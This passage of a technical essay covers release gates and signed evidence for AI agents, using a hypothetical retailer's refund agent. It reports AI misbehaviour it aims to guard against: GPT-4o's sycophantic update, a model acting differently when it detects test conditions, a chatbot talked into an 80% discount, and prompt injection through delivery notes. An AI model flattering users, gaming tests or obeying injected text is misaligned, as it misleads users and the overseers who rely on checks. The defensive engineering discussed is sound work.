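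Some expert testers were concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

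OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account, but this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the company had little reason to volunteer that it had been in a hurry. It describes pressure from good numbers on one side and a vague unease on the other.

A gate enforcing OpenAI's rules of April 2025 would almost certainly have passed the update, since OpenAI reports no failed blocking test. It might even have done worse than the people did, because they heard that something was off and could have stopped the launch, while a gate limited to test scores could not have used that information.

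OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment checks, which a gate can enforce. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to give the spot checks more weight in the final decision.

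OpenAI doesn't say how many of its GPT-4o updates testers called slightly off, so it is hard to judge how much weight their comments on this one deserve. It had released five major updates to the model in about a year before it published this account. If testers said this only about this update, their unease was a strong warning. But if they say it about every update, a rule that blocks release whenever testers are uneasy would block them all.

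### Skipped reviews and wrong judgements

A program can check whether a board approved a model before a test began, as reliably as the records allow. It can't check whether a model is too eager to please until somebody has thought of the problem, written a test for it and chosen a threshold. Tighter enforcement would have helped with the Indian test, but with the sycophantic update it would have enforced a list of checks that didn't cover the problem.

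The retailer could make the second kind of mistake with all five controls active. Suppose a new version of its agent scores better with customers in a trial, mainly because it has stopped arguing about small refunds. An employee who tested it writes that it "gives in a bit fast". In Black Friday week the agent handles 20,000 refund claims and wrongly grants an extra 5% of them, at an average of $60. The retailer loses $60,000, though every refund is well below the $200 cap. The monitor might detect the increase, but refunds rise that week anyway.

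The retailer could add a test with a few hundred false claims and block any version that pays more than a set share of them. That would work well, but someone would first have to take the employee's remark seriously.

OpenAI's two GPT-4o cases and Microsoft's test became public because insiders talked or because millions of people could see the fault. These three cases can't show how often reviews fail, since a review that stops a bad release rarely makes the news. None of them involves a retailer, so they also don't show whether any business has launched an agent for a sales season with required controls missing.

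A gate can hold up a release over a tester's doubts without assessing whether they are justified. The retailer could let any tester file an objection, and have the pipeline block the release until a named manager has answered every objection in writing. The employee's remark about refunds would then delay the launch until a manager answered it. The pipeline can check only that an answer exists, so a manager in a hurry could type "noted" and the release would go ahead, with the manager's name on the record.

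## Turning "safety controls are on" into conditions a machine can test

The gate needs conditions that a program can check against the running system and that are false when a control doesn't work. Without them, a gate that accepts "noted" as an answer to an objection would also accept "enabled" as proof that a refund cap works.

### Declared, configured, placed, effective

A declared control is listed in the release. A configured control has live settings that match the ones the firm approved. A placed control sits where the agent's actions have to pass through it. An effective control works when tested. The table applies these four levels of proof to two of the retailer's controls.

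| | Refund cap | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The manifest lists a refund cap. | The manifest lists a monitor. |
| Configured | The live limit is $200, in blocking mode. | The alert threshold is $10,000 of refunds in an hour, across all conversations. |
| Placed | Every route from the agent to the payment system passes through the cap. | The monitor counts refunds from the payment system's records, not from the agent's reports. |
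| Effective | A test refund of $200.01 fails and one of $200 succeeds. | A burst of dummy refunds triggers an alert, and the person on call acknowledges it within ten minutes. |

When the engineer left the cap in recording mode after the load test, the control was declared but wrongly configured. The gate could find this fault by reading the setting or by sending a probe, a test input that shows whether a control responds as it should, but it needs to do both. If somebody has mistakenly set the cap at $240, it will refuse the gate's $250 test refund but still allow one of $230, so at least one probe should be right at the intended limit. The payment system will also refuse any refund on a dummy order that has expired, and a gate that checked only for a refusal would then pass a cap that does nothing. The gate therefore also sends a refund that should succeed and reads the error code on each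 refusal.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, gives similar advice about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with permissive default settings. It recommends that, before deployment, firms attempt actions the agent must not take and see whether the restrictions stop them.

A passing probe verifies the control only on the route it took. Suppose the retailer's agent can also issue store credit through the loyalty system, which the cap doesn't cover. Every refund probe would pass, but the agent could still issue $500 in credit. To test placement, the gate has to work from a list of every tool that can move money and confirm that the agent's credentials don't let it reach the payment system directly.

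A check's placement includes when it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, explains that developers can run an input check either before the agent starts or alongside it. Running them together saves time, but the agent may already have started work by the time the check blocks the input. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes running them in parallel as the default. This is tolerable for an agent that only writes text, but the check has to finish before an agent that pays refunds can start.

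The monitor can have the right settings and still fail because nobody reads its alerts. Suppose it alerts whoever is on the rota, and the rota still names an engineer who left in September. The threshold is right, the data arrives and the alert goes out on time, so the monitor is declared, configured and placed, but it isn't effective. Only a test that waits for a human reply will find this fault. The retailer should run at least one such test at night, even if that makes the gate unpopular, because an afternoon test shows only who answers in the afternoon.

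### The rule

Let *r* be a release in risk tier *k*, and let *C*(*k*) be the set of controls that the firm requires for that tier. At time *t*, the gate applies this rule:

Allow(*r*, *t*) only if, for every *c* in *C*(*k*): Present(*c*) ∧ Match(*c*) ∧ Probes(*c*) ∧ *t* < Expiry(*c*)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Present(*c*) is true if the release lists the control and the agent's actions pass through it. Match(*c*) is true if the control's live configuration is the approved one. Probes(*c*) is true if the control passes all its probes. Expiry(*c*) is the time at which the control's evidence stops counting. The gate allows a release only if every control required for the release's tier is present, matches its approved configuration, passes its probes and has evidence that has not expired.

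Evidence needs to expire because an engineer could change the cap on Monday after it passed a test on Friday. The retailer might accept a reading of the cap's settings for an hour and a long test of the filter for a week, as long as neither the filter nor the agent has changed.

Requiring every condition to pass matters most when a release is good in nearly every respect. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness score that combines four marks out of 100, for the agent's behaviour, the quality of its context, compliance and governance. The score is a geometric mean, which a low mark pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. If an agent gets 95 on three of them and 40 on governance because nobody is on call, the ordinary average is 81 and the geometric mean is about 77, so the combined score still mostly hides the weak mark. Bousetouane therefore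 adds hard blocks that keep the final score below the level needed for release if there is a breach of tool use, a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence, however good the rest is.

Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the software that calculates the score. He checked whether low scores predict failures on unseen test cases in that software, but not whether they predict incidents in service. The case for hard blocks doesn't depend on those results. With hard blocks in place, the score is mainly useful for showing a team what to improve. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates mandatory gates from diagnostic metrics. It recommends first setting hard limits on catastrophic events and rule violations, then improving success rates, speed and cost within those limits.

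A rule that joins its conditions only with "and" also ensures that making a release worse can never get it through. *SAGE* proves in one line that, under its own release rule, no failed check, new blocking finding or expired record can turn a refusal into a pass. But real rules gain exceptions, which can break this guarantee. For example, if the retailer adds "skip the probes when staging is down", an engineer can get a faulty release through by breaking staging.

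### What sets the risk tier

An agent that only looks up parcels doesn't need a refund cap. To decide which controls a release needs, OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. IMDA adds factors that make a failure more likely, such as freedom to plan its own steps and exposure to outside content that may carry a prompt injection. The retailer's agent has that exposure because anyone with a web browser can send it messages.

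IMDA's framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that sells business automation and uses an agent for its own IT support. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of support ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the middle 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes production deployments and changes to permissions.

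Dayos calls its lowest tier fully reversible, which seems overstated, because reversibility has to cover the consequences of an action as well as the setting the agent changed. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can reset it again, but it can't undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Similarly, the retailer can cancel a discount code without losing money only until a customer uses it.

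The retailer might use three tiers:

| Tier | What the agent can do | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up orders and answer questions | Filter, action log, stop switch |
| 2 | Prepare refunds for an employee to approve | Filter, action log, stop switch, monitor |
| 3 | Issue refunds and discount codes itself | All five |

These correspond roughly to Levels 1 to 3 of *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating business agents. Its levels run from 0, an experiment confined to a sandbox, to 4, an agent that carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring. *CAGE-1* advises most firms to begin at Levels 1 and 2. If the retailer followed this advice, it would launch an agent that drafts refunds and would have to pay people to approve them during its busiest week.

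*CAGE-1*'s upper levels combine what an agent may do with how well the firm controls it, since Level 4 adds enforcement, evidence and regular review. That is fine for describing a mature system, but a gate should set the tier only by what the agent can do. Otherwise, a missing monitor could move the retailer's agent down a tier, where the release would need fewer controls and could pass *because* the monitor was missing.

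The tier should also come from the tools in the manifest, not from a box the product team ticks. A program can assign a release to the tier of its riskiest tool, and treat any unrated tool as tier 3. This still misses risky combinations of tools. Changing a delivery address and resending a lost parcel are both modest powers, but an agent with both can send a fraudster free goods. A program can't identify and rate such pairs, so a person has to.

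An agent's tier can determine how it is reviewed as well as which controls it needs. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, gives agents with little autonomy a light review and escalates the most autonomous ones to its enterprise architects. It is also building a layer that enforces policy while agents run, which it plans to have in place before enabling the higher levels of autonomy.

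### Agents that start other agents

A single release can contain several agents. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a triage agent receives a customer's question about a recent purchase and hands the conversation to an order agent, which has a tool for starting refunds. The triage agent can't start refunds itself, but the release belongs in tier 3 because a customer who talks to the triage agent can reach the refund tool.

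Controls on one agent don't automatically apply to the next. In OpenAI's software, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. A filter could therefore pass every probe sent to the first agent but never screen what the order agent reads, such as an instruction that a fraudster typed into the delivery notes. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. The retailer's cap is already there, so it covers any agent that pays through the same service. But a limit on each request wouldn't stop three helpers from each refunding $200 of a $600 order, so the cap also has to apply to the total refunded on each order.

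Sub-agents also complicate the action log and the stop switch. IMDA observes that authentication systems are typically designed for a single, unique individual and work poorly when an agent starts sub-agents. It recommends giving every agent its own identity, issued from a central system and tied to a supervising agent, person or department. Otherwise the log may not show which agent paid a refund, and a switch that revokes the main agent's credentials may leave a sub-agent running.

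The gate can test all this in staging. It has the agent start a helper, has the helper request $250, and checks that the cap blocks the request and that the log records the helper by name. Then it triggers the stop switch and confirms that both agents lose their tools. These tests only work if the platform forbids the agent from giving a helper tools that aren't in the manifest, since otherwise the gate can't work out the tier.

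### How many probes are enough

The retailer learns more about the refund cap from a dozen well-chosen cases with different amounts, currencies and routes than from repeating the same test. If a filter is itself a model, the retailer needs to estimate how many bad messages get through.

Suppose the filter misses a share *p* of bad messages. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent probes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does catch them all, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

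(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or about 1% after 300 clean probes.

| Clean probes | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Misses per 1,000 bad messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The survey mentioned above reports that many teams tolerate a catastrophic failure rate of less than 0.1% on high-risk test scenarios. To support that figure at this level of confidence, a team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. In a run of 300 tests, one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

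A clean run is weaker evidence than it looks. A filter that misses one bad message in 500 has about a 55% chance of catching all 300 probes in a test. For a filter that misses one in 100, the chance is only about 5%, but it rises to about 40% if a team runs ten fresh batches and submits the best one. Some reruns are legitimate, because checks can fail for reasons unrelated to the control, but the gate has to keep the results of every run.

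The probes also have to be independent. If the retailer's 300 probes are ten attacks in thirty wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the filter, the retailer has effectively run only ten probes, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. The bound also holds only if real inputs come from the same mix as the test inputs. Fraudsters look for a message that works, share it and send it again, so a filter with a 1% miss rate in testing could miss every message from a fraud ring that has found one that gets through.

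A second filter helps less if it shares a weakness with the first. In *SAGE*, Mahdi Eslamimehr calculates the effect. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. But if there is a 2% chance of something that could defeat both at once, such as a flaw in a model they both rely on, the bound on joint misses rises to 2% + 98% × 0.25%, or about 2.2%. A third filter with the same weakness lowers the bound to 2.0%, and adding more such filters cannot bring it below 2%. Adding a filter built on a different model would probably help more than adding a third one built on the same model.

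### The release manifest in *SAGE*

The release manifest in *SAGE* is a useful pattern for an agent that refunds late parcels, because a program can evaluate every field in it. Eslamimehr designed *SAGE* for very different systems, models that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

| Field | Content in *SAGE* | What the retailer could put there |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | A fingerprint of the exact model, prompt, tools and routing | The version with the reworded refund instructions |
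| *q* and *β*, for each risk domain | The assessed risk and the most that the firm allows | The share of false refund claims that the agent pays, and a limit of 1% |
| *A*, *M*, *R*, *S*, *X* | Readiness bits, each true or false, for access, monitoring, rollback, security and approval | The same five, plus a bit for each required control |
| *O* | Unresolved findings that block release | A tester's unanswered objection |
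| *t*exp | The expiry time | The Saturday on which the freeze begins |
| *σ* | A signature over the record | The same |

The risk domains are cyber, chemical and biological, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment. A release is eligible at time *t* only if the signature is valid, *t* is earlier than *t*exp, *O* is empty, all five readiness bits are true and *q* ≤ *β* in every domain. The full record also lists the agent's tier, the risks the firm has accepted, the test versions and the approvers' roles.

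The retailer should compare *β* with an upper bound for *q*, which makes the gate harder to pass. Suppose it sets *β* at 0.5% for false refund claims, and the agent refuses all 300 in the test. The upper bound is still 1%, so the gate blocks the release. The team would need about 600 tests without a failure to pass. Because running fewer tests makes it harder to pass, the rule discourages teams from cutting back on testing in the week before Black Friday.

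The readiness bits are the weaker part. *M* is true when monitoring is ready, but the formula doesn't include a test for that. A hurried team could set *M* by hand, and it would then record only the team's claim that monitoring is ready. Elsewhere in the design, Eslamimehr requires a rollback rehearsal, which is closer to the kind of test needed. The retailer should let only the probe program set the bits. Eslamimehr points out that identical fingerprints don't show that a manifest is true, and neither does a signature.

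### What Eslamimehr tested

The experiment in *SAGE* tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but did not test the gate itself. Eslamimehr sent each model 84 prompts, without tools and with one response per prompt. Of the 840 calls, 794 returned a response. Other models then judged the responses, but only 449 of 1,588 judging attempts succeeded, covering 375 responses. Among the eight models with enough data to compare, average harmful compliance ranged from 0 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

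Those low scores are weak evidence for releasing a model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, for example, but only 30 of its responses had a usable judgement, and some of the prompts in the study were harmless. Even if all 30 had been answers to dangerous requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 9.5%. Eslamimehr warns that a score of zero doesn't imply a negligible risk.

He also checked the logic of the design with PRISM, a program that explores every state a small abstract system can reach. One of his two systems has eight states and represents the life of a release. PRISM confirmed that the release goes live only if all its prerequisites hold, that every breach leads to containment or rollback, and that an expired or altered manifest takes the release out of service. The other has nine states and covers who may authorise disclosures to outsiders. Separate automated tests ran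 more than 10,000 cases through parts of the logic.

This is decent evidence that the rules don't contradict each other. It can't show that a gate reads the right setting on a real payment service, or that anyone answers the alerts. The services that would sign manifests, admit releases, monitor them and roll them back exist in *SAGE* only as specifications. Eslamimehr therefore has no figures for how many bad releases such a gate would stop, or how many good ones it would wrongly block.

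### Properties that resist testing

Probes are least reliable when the model behaves differently in tests than in service. In staging, the retailer's customers have names like "Test User 4", the orders never ship and every third message is an attempted fraud. If the model picks up on these cues and acts more carefully, the gate measures the careful behaviour. The retailer can make the tests more realistic, for instance by replaying old customer conversations with the names removed, but it can't be sure it has removed every cue.

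This is a strong reason to rely on controls outside the model. A cap that compares two numbers works the same way no matter who makes the request. It can still differ between staging and production because the two have separate settings, so the gate should also probe the production cap with a dummy account before customers arrive. IMDA likewise prefers deterministic limits, and recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

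Long conversations are also hard to cover. The *SAGE* experiment had no chat history, which Eslamimehr notes removes one way harmful help can build up. The customer who reportedly talked a small firm's chatbot into an 80% discount needed an hour to do it, so a test set of single messages would have missed the problem. The retailer can write hour-long probes, but each takes far longer to run than a single message, and 300 of them may not fit into the week.

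A probe also cannot establish that the requirement is right. The gate can confirm that the cap is $200, but someone has to decide whether that is too much for an agent that handles 20,000 claims a week. The gate can confirm that the person on call answers one test alert in a quiet week, but on Black Friday the same person might get forty alerts in an hour, most of them caused by ordinary returns, and start to ignore them.

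## Signed evidence that the checks were passed

Suppose the retailer's gate reads a file containing the line "filter test: passed". The product team wrote the file and wants to launch on Thursday. The line can be false even if nobody lied. An engineer may have copied the file from last month's release, or typed "passed" because a colleague said the test was nearly finished. The gate then applies its rule correctly to a false statement and lets the release through.

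To rely on that line, the gate has to establish who ran the test, which version of the agent they tested, and whether anyone has changed the record since. Digests and signatures, both standard cryptographic tools, make this possible.

### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short number that a program calculates from a file's bytes. The calculation is usually SHA-256, whose result is written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Two files could in principle share a digest, but nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256. A gate that has the digest of the tested package can therefore check whether the package it receives is the same one.

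A digital signature shows who vouches for the file, which a digest can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer, which may be a program, has two linked keys, both very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a record, it combines the record with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the exact record. If somebody later changes "failed" to "passed", the signature no longer matches, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

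### One attestation, from the test service to the gate

SLSA is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software from tampering between the developer and the user. Its *Software attestations* explains that a bare signature on a release package conveys only one fact, which the signer and verifier must agree on beforehand. The signature might mean "we built this" or "this is fit for release", and each further meaning needs its own keys.

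An attestation is a signed statement that a named check was done on a named item, with a given result. Because the statement is machine-readable, one key can sign attestations for many kinds of fact. In SLSA's model, an attestation has three layers. The innermost holds the details of the check, the middle one ties them to an item by its digest, and the outer one adds the signature.

At the retailer, the security team runs a test service. On Tuesday at 14:00 the service finishes sending 300 bad messages to the agent's filter. It computes the digest of the release package, which contains everything in the manifest, and signs this record:

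| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item digest | The SHA-256 digest of the release package |
| Check | Filter test, with a digest of the file that holds the 300 messages |
| Result | Passed, 300 blocked and none missed |
| Signer | The retailer's test service |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:00 |
| Expiry | The following Tuesday, 14:00 |

The retailer can use the test-result format from in-toto, an open project for recording how people produce software. The format has fields for the overall result, the test's configuration, and the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. The retailer adds the time and the expiry.

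On Thursday the pipeline submits the release. The gate computes the package's digest itself, finds the attestation for that digest and checks the signature against the test service's public key. It then confirms that the attestation is for the required check, records a pass and has not expired. The gate accepts this as evidence that the filter passed its probes and moves on to the other controls.

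Suppose instead that on Wednesday the developer added a sentence about Black Friday delivery times to the prompt. Tuesday's attestation is still genuine and has five days left, but the package has a new digest, and the gate finds no filter test for it. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match items purely by digest, so the package's unchanged name makes no difference. The gate blocks the release and reports that the filter test is missing.

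A gate that compares digests can't distinguish a harmless edit to the prompt from a harmful one, so it requires a rerun after either. The team will probably find this pedantic, since most of the time the rerun will give the same result. The retailer can reduce the number of reruns by choosing what each digest covers. If the part of the filter that screens customers' messages is a separate program, its test can refer to that program's digest alone and remain valid when the prompt changes. The part that screens the agent's replies needs a new test, because the edit may change what the agent writes.

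### in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA

A firm that wants signed evidence of passed checks can take most of the parts from open projects. in-toto supplies the format of the statement and formats for common checks. It also defines procedures for verifying attestations. Its maintainers wrote in a guest post for SLSA that this surprises people who know in-toto only as a format. The in-toto project describes its attestation framework as still under development.

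Sigstore handles the signing. It links each signature to an identity instead of a permanent key, so a firm doesn't have to keep a private key secret for years and warn everyone if it leaks. The signer proves its identity with an account, and a Sigstore service issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. Sigstore then records the signing in a log called Rekor.

Rekor is append-only, meaning people can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes the security firm's work on rekor-monitor, a Sigstore tool that watches the log and notifies developers of new signatures on their packages, so they can spot any they didn't make. The retailer could use a similar log to prevent teams from hiding failed runs, by having its test service sign and log failures as well as passes.

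SLSA's *Build* track grades how hard it is to fake the record of how a package was built. At Level 1 the record exists but is "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2 a hosted build platform creates and signs it. At Level 3 the platform also keeps the signing key away from the build steps that the software's developers write. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November, added a second track for how developers write, review and manage source code.

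SLSA also has a format for summarizing a whole verification. The summary records who verified the item, when, against which version of the policy, and whether the item passed. The retailer's gate could sign such a summary after each decision, so the platform that later starts the agent would have one record to check instead of a dozen.

These tools are widely used. Sigstore lists the software repositories Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central among those that have adopted Sigstore-signed in-toto attestations since 2024, and NVIDIA's catalogue began signing models in July 2025. This is good evidence that firms can sign and check software at scale, but not evidence about refund caps, because the projects mainly deal with where software came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. SLSA does not cover code quality, so a package could meet its Build Level 3 and still contain an agent with no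 working controls.

### Allow, quarantine or block

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, apply these tools to language models. Their position paper, from March 2026, proposes a "promotion gate" that a model, dataset or software package has to pass before a firm trains with it, fine-tunes it or deploys it. Two sets of claims accompany each item:

- Training claims describe how somebody made it, including the data, the code, the settings and the computing environment.
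- Release claims describe how to use it safely, including its digest, its file format, any code inside it, the results of scans and evaluations, and the permissions it needs.

The gate first checks the file format, then verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the files. For high-risk items, it can also accept reports from tools that monitor the item as it runs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records the reasons.

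In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model from a public hub to fine-tune it. The release claims do not identify a signer, and the file format allows code to run when a program loads the model. The gate quarantines the model and records the missing claims, the scan findings and possible remedies, such as repackaging the model in a permitted format or supplying a signature. The firm may also load the model in an isolated environment, and if that produces signs of high risk, the gate changes its decision to block.

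Quarantine suits a download because the team can usually work on something else while it waits. At the retailer's final gate, quarantine and block have the same effect on customers, since the agent stays offline either way, but the team responds differently, rerunning a filter test that has expired or improving a filter that has failed its test.

Tan and colleagues intend quarantine to support human review, but relying on that review is risky under a deadline. On Thursday afternoon the reviewer would be somebody like the head of customer operations, who can't test the filter himself. The retailer would do better to release an agent from quarantine only on new evidence, and to treat any other release as an override.

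The paper contains no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to run the gate on several known kinds of supply-chain threat and report its coverage, which they define as the share of steps in those scenarios at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. They also plan to count false alarms on clean files, which will matter just as much because a gate that flagged everything would have 100% coverage. They intend to measure the delay the gate adds and how often people make exceptions to its policies. They don't expect it to catch every subtle fault in a model's behaviour.

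### Evidence for one particular request

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) starts from how institutions control powerful professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate authority, but she doesn't have to submit her reasoning to a monitor. The paper applies this pattern to irreversible actions by AI agents, and one of its two examples is an agent deploying a software feature it has written.

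The agent first declares its intended action to a central program, the hub. The hub gives it a random identifier for this one request and a list of the evidence required. The agent then collects attestations from three services, which cover the tests, the code review and the security scan. Each service signs its result together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries the evidence but doesn't have the services' private keys, so it can't produce any itself. When it hands the evidence over, the hub works through four checks:

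1. It looks up the public key of each service and verifies the signature. An unknown signer or a signature that doesn't fit ends the request.
2. It compares the identifier in each attestation with the declared request, which rules out evidence from an earlier deployment.
3. It rejects any attestation that has expired.
4. It confirms that every required attestation is there, and refuses if one is missing.

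The hub applies the release policy to the signed facts only after that. In the example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved, and there must be no unresolved comments and no high or critical vulnerabilities. The hub denies anything the policy doesn't permit.

The identifier links evidence to a request, and the digest in the retailer's filter test links that test to a package. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample attestation has an identifier but no digest of the build, so that record alone doesn't show which build passed the tests. The retailer needs both links, but a filter test run on Tuesday can't include an identifier that the gate issues on Thursday. One solution is to accept the filter test result for a week based on its digest, and to run the short probes of the refund cap, action log and stop switch after the request, with the identifier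 in each result.

Even fresh evidence can be out of date, because a fact may change between the check and the action. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this, and that an expiry time only limits the gap. Some facts, such as the setting of the refund cap, can change abruptly. For facts of this kind, he recommends a very short validity period or another check immediately before the action.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but reports no measurements, so the paper doesn't show how much delay the scheme adds or how often it would refuse a sound release. He expects collecting evidence to be too burdensome for many routine actions. That burden matters little for a retailer that releases a new version of its agent a few times a week.

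### Covering everything that determines what will run

Suppose the head of customer operations reads and approves the agent's prompt, and the gate stores a digest of the prompt file. The live agent also depends on its tool descriptions, the filter's settings and the refund policy it quotes to customers. Somebody could change any of these after the approval, and the digest of the prompt would still match.

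This happens often in ordinary development. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied the history of 20 public code repositories. In each one, Hossen picked a file that a reviewer might approve, such as a deployment script, and traced the other files in the repository that determine what the run does. Of the 542 changes to these sets of files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged.

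The percentage is only a rough guide. Hossen selected repositories in which the approved file relies on other files, and a single repository accounts for 130 of the 296 changes. Without that repository, the percentage is 43.6%. Even 10% would be a good reason not to base an approval on one file.

An approval therefore has to cover every file that determines what will run. The simplest way is to approve a snapshot of the whole repository and run exactly that snapshot, which Hossen recommends wherever possible. The retailer's manifest also works if it lists every such file, but that is hard to judge from the record alone. When Hossen asked two coding agents to make approval records for a set of files, the records covered every required file in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the other three omitted all 42 files that described what a deployment would create, although their digests were correct for the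 files they included. Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the digest itself and treat the agent's list of files only as a proposal. For example, the gate can check that list against the inputs the deployment tool reports.

When a model runs on a supplier's servers, the retailer has no copy from which to compute a digest, so the manifest can hold only the name of the model's version. That name should refer to one fixed version, since a label like "latest" may refer to a different model next week. The retailer still has to rely on the supplier's assurance that the version hasn't changed.

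### Who should sign

A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but the statement can still be wrong. Salfeld-Nebgen lists this among the limits of his design, in which the hub can verify that a service signed a result but not that the result is true. If most of the retailer's 300 bad messages are rewordings of a few originals, the test service will sign a pass that is authentic and recent but nearly worthless. The digest of the message file helps a little, because the gate can require a set of messages that the security team has approved, but someone on that team still has to judge whether the messages are a good test.

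The security team, not the team launching the agent, should control the signing key, the test messages and the pass mark. If one of the launching team's build steps can read the key, the team can sign "passed" without running the test, and the evidence is no better than the file it used to fill in by hand. Even without the key, a team that can edit the test messages or the pass mark can make the test easy and have the test service sign the result.

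The same applies to AI agents. A coding agent that prepares the release may request the tests and deliver the results, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's design, but it shouldn't be able to sign the results. The gate also shouldn't accept the customer-service agent's own report that its filter is on, for the same reason that the retailer keeps its controls outside the agent.

Each signing key should be valid only for its own kind of statement. SLSA requires anyone who relies on a verification summary to accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier. At the retailer, the test service's key would be valid for filter test results but not for a manager's answer to a tester's objection.

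SLSA and Salfeld-Nebgen disagree somewhat about how many signers to have. SLSA advises firms to trust as few platforms as possible, because each one takes work to secure and gives an attacker another target. Salfeld-Nebgen wants a separate authority for each condition, so that no single party supplies the whole basis for a decision. Five signers for five controls would be a lot for a retailer to manage. Two seem reasonable, with the payments team's system signing for the refund cap and the security team's test service for the other four controls.

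In a small firm, the same three engineers may build the agent and run the test service, which rules out full independence. Signing is still worthwhile. According to SLSA, even Level 2, which may be easy for a determined person to defeat, should deter employees who could lose their jobs for evading a control. A tired engineer might type "passed" in the belief that it will be true by the evening, but far fewer engineers would take a key from another system to forge a test result.

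## Where in the pipeline a deployment is blocked

A program has to check for the signed evidence and stop the release if it is missing. The retailer can put that program on the developer's machine, in code review, in the build pipeline or on the platform that runs the agent.

### Four places to check

Suppose the developer who reworded the refund instructions also gives the agent a new tool that issues store credit, and forgets to list it in the manifest. A check in her editor could flag this within seconds, while she still remembers why she added the tool. In code review, where a colleague reads the change before it joins the shared code, the same check could post a comment that both of them see. The pipeline might fail the build half an hour later. If the check runs only on the platform, she finds out when the launch fails on Thursday evening.

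| Place | What the check sees | When the team finds out | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | The files she is editing | Within seconds | Changes by anyone who hasn't installed the check or has switched it off |
| Code review | The proposed change and the discussion of it | Before the change joins the shared code | Changes that skip review, and settings that people change directly in live systems |
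| Build pipeline | The finished package, its test results and its attestations | After the build | Releases that somebody starts by hand or through another pipeline |
| Platform | Every request to start or change software there | At launch | Copies that are already running, and agents on other platforms |

CNCF compares the same four places and rates the platform check as the strongest, but the last to give feedback. It argues for moving some checks into code review, using tools that run in the reviewer's browser. These tools have no access to the live system, and anyone can bypass them. CNCF reports that in early use they caught a meaningful share of problems before the code was merged, but it gives no figures.

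The two early checks would have missed the refund cap that an engineer left in recording mode, because he changed a live setting and there was no edited file to inspect. A probe in the pipeline could have found the fault, but only for releases that go through the pipeline. An engineer with the right password can bypass it by starting the agent from a laptop.

The blocking check should be on the platform, because every deployment goes through it, whichever route it takes. The retailer should still run the same rules earlier as warnings, since a missing attestation is easier to fix days before launch than just before it. All four places should read the same copy of the rules; otherwise a release can pass the pipeline under an old version and fail at launch under the current one.

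### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs software in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. It starts containers in small groups called pods, and each copy of the retailer's agent is one pod. The machines that Kubernetes manages together form a cluster. Requests to change anything in the cluster go to a program called the API server, so that server is a good place for a gate.

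Admission control is a check that the platform makes when something asks to run on it. Kubernetes places this check after the API server has established who is asking and what they may do, but before it stores the request. For the retailer's agent it goes as follows:

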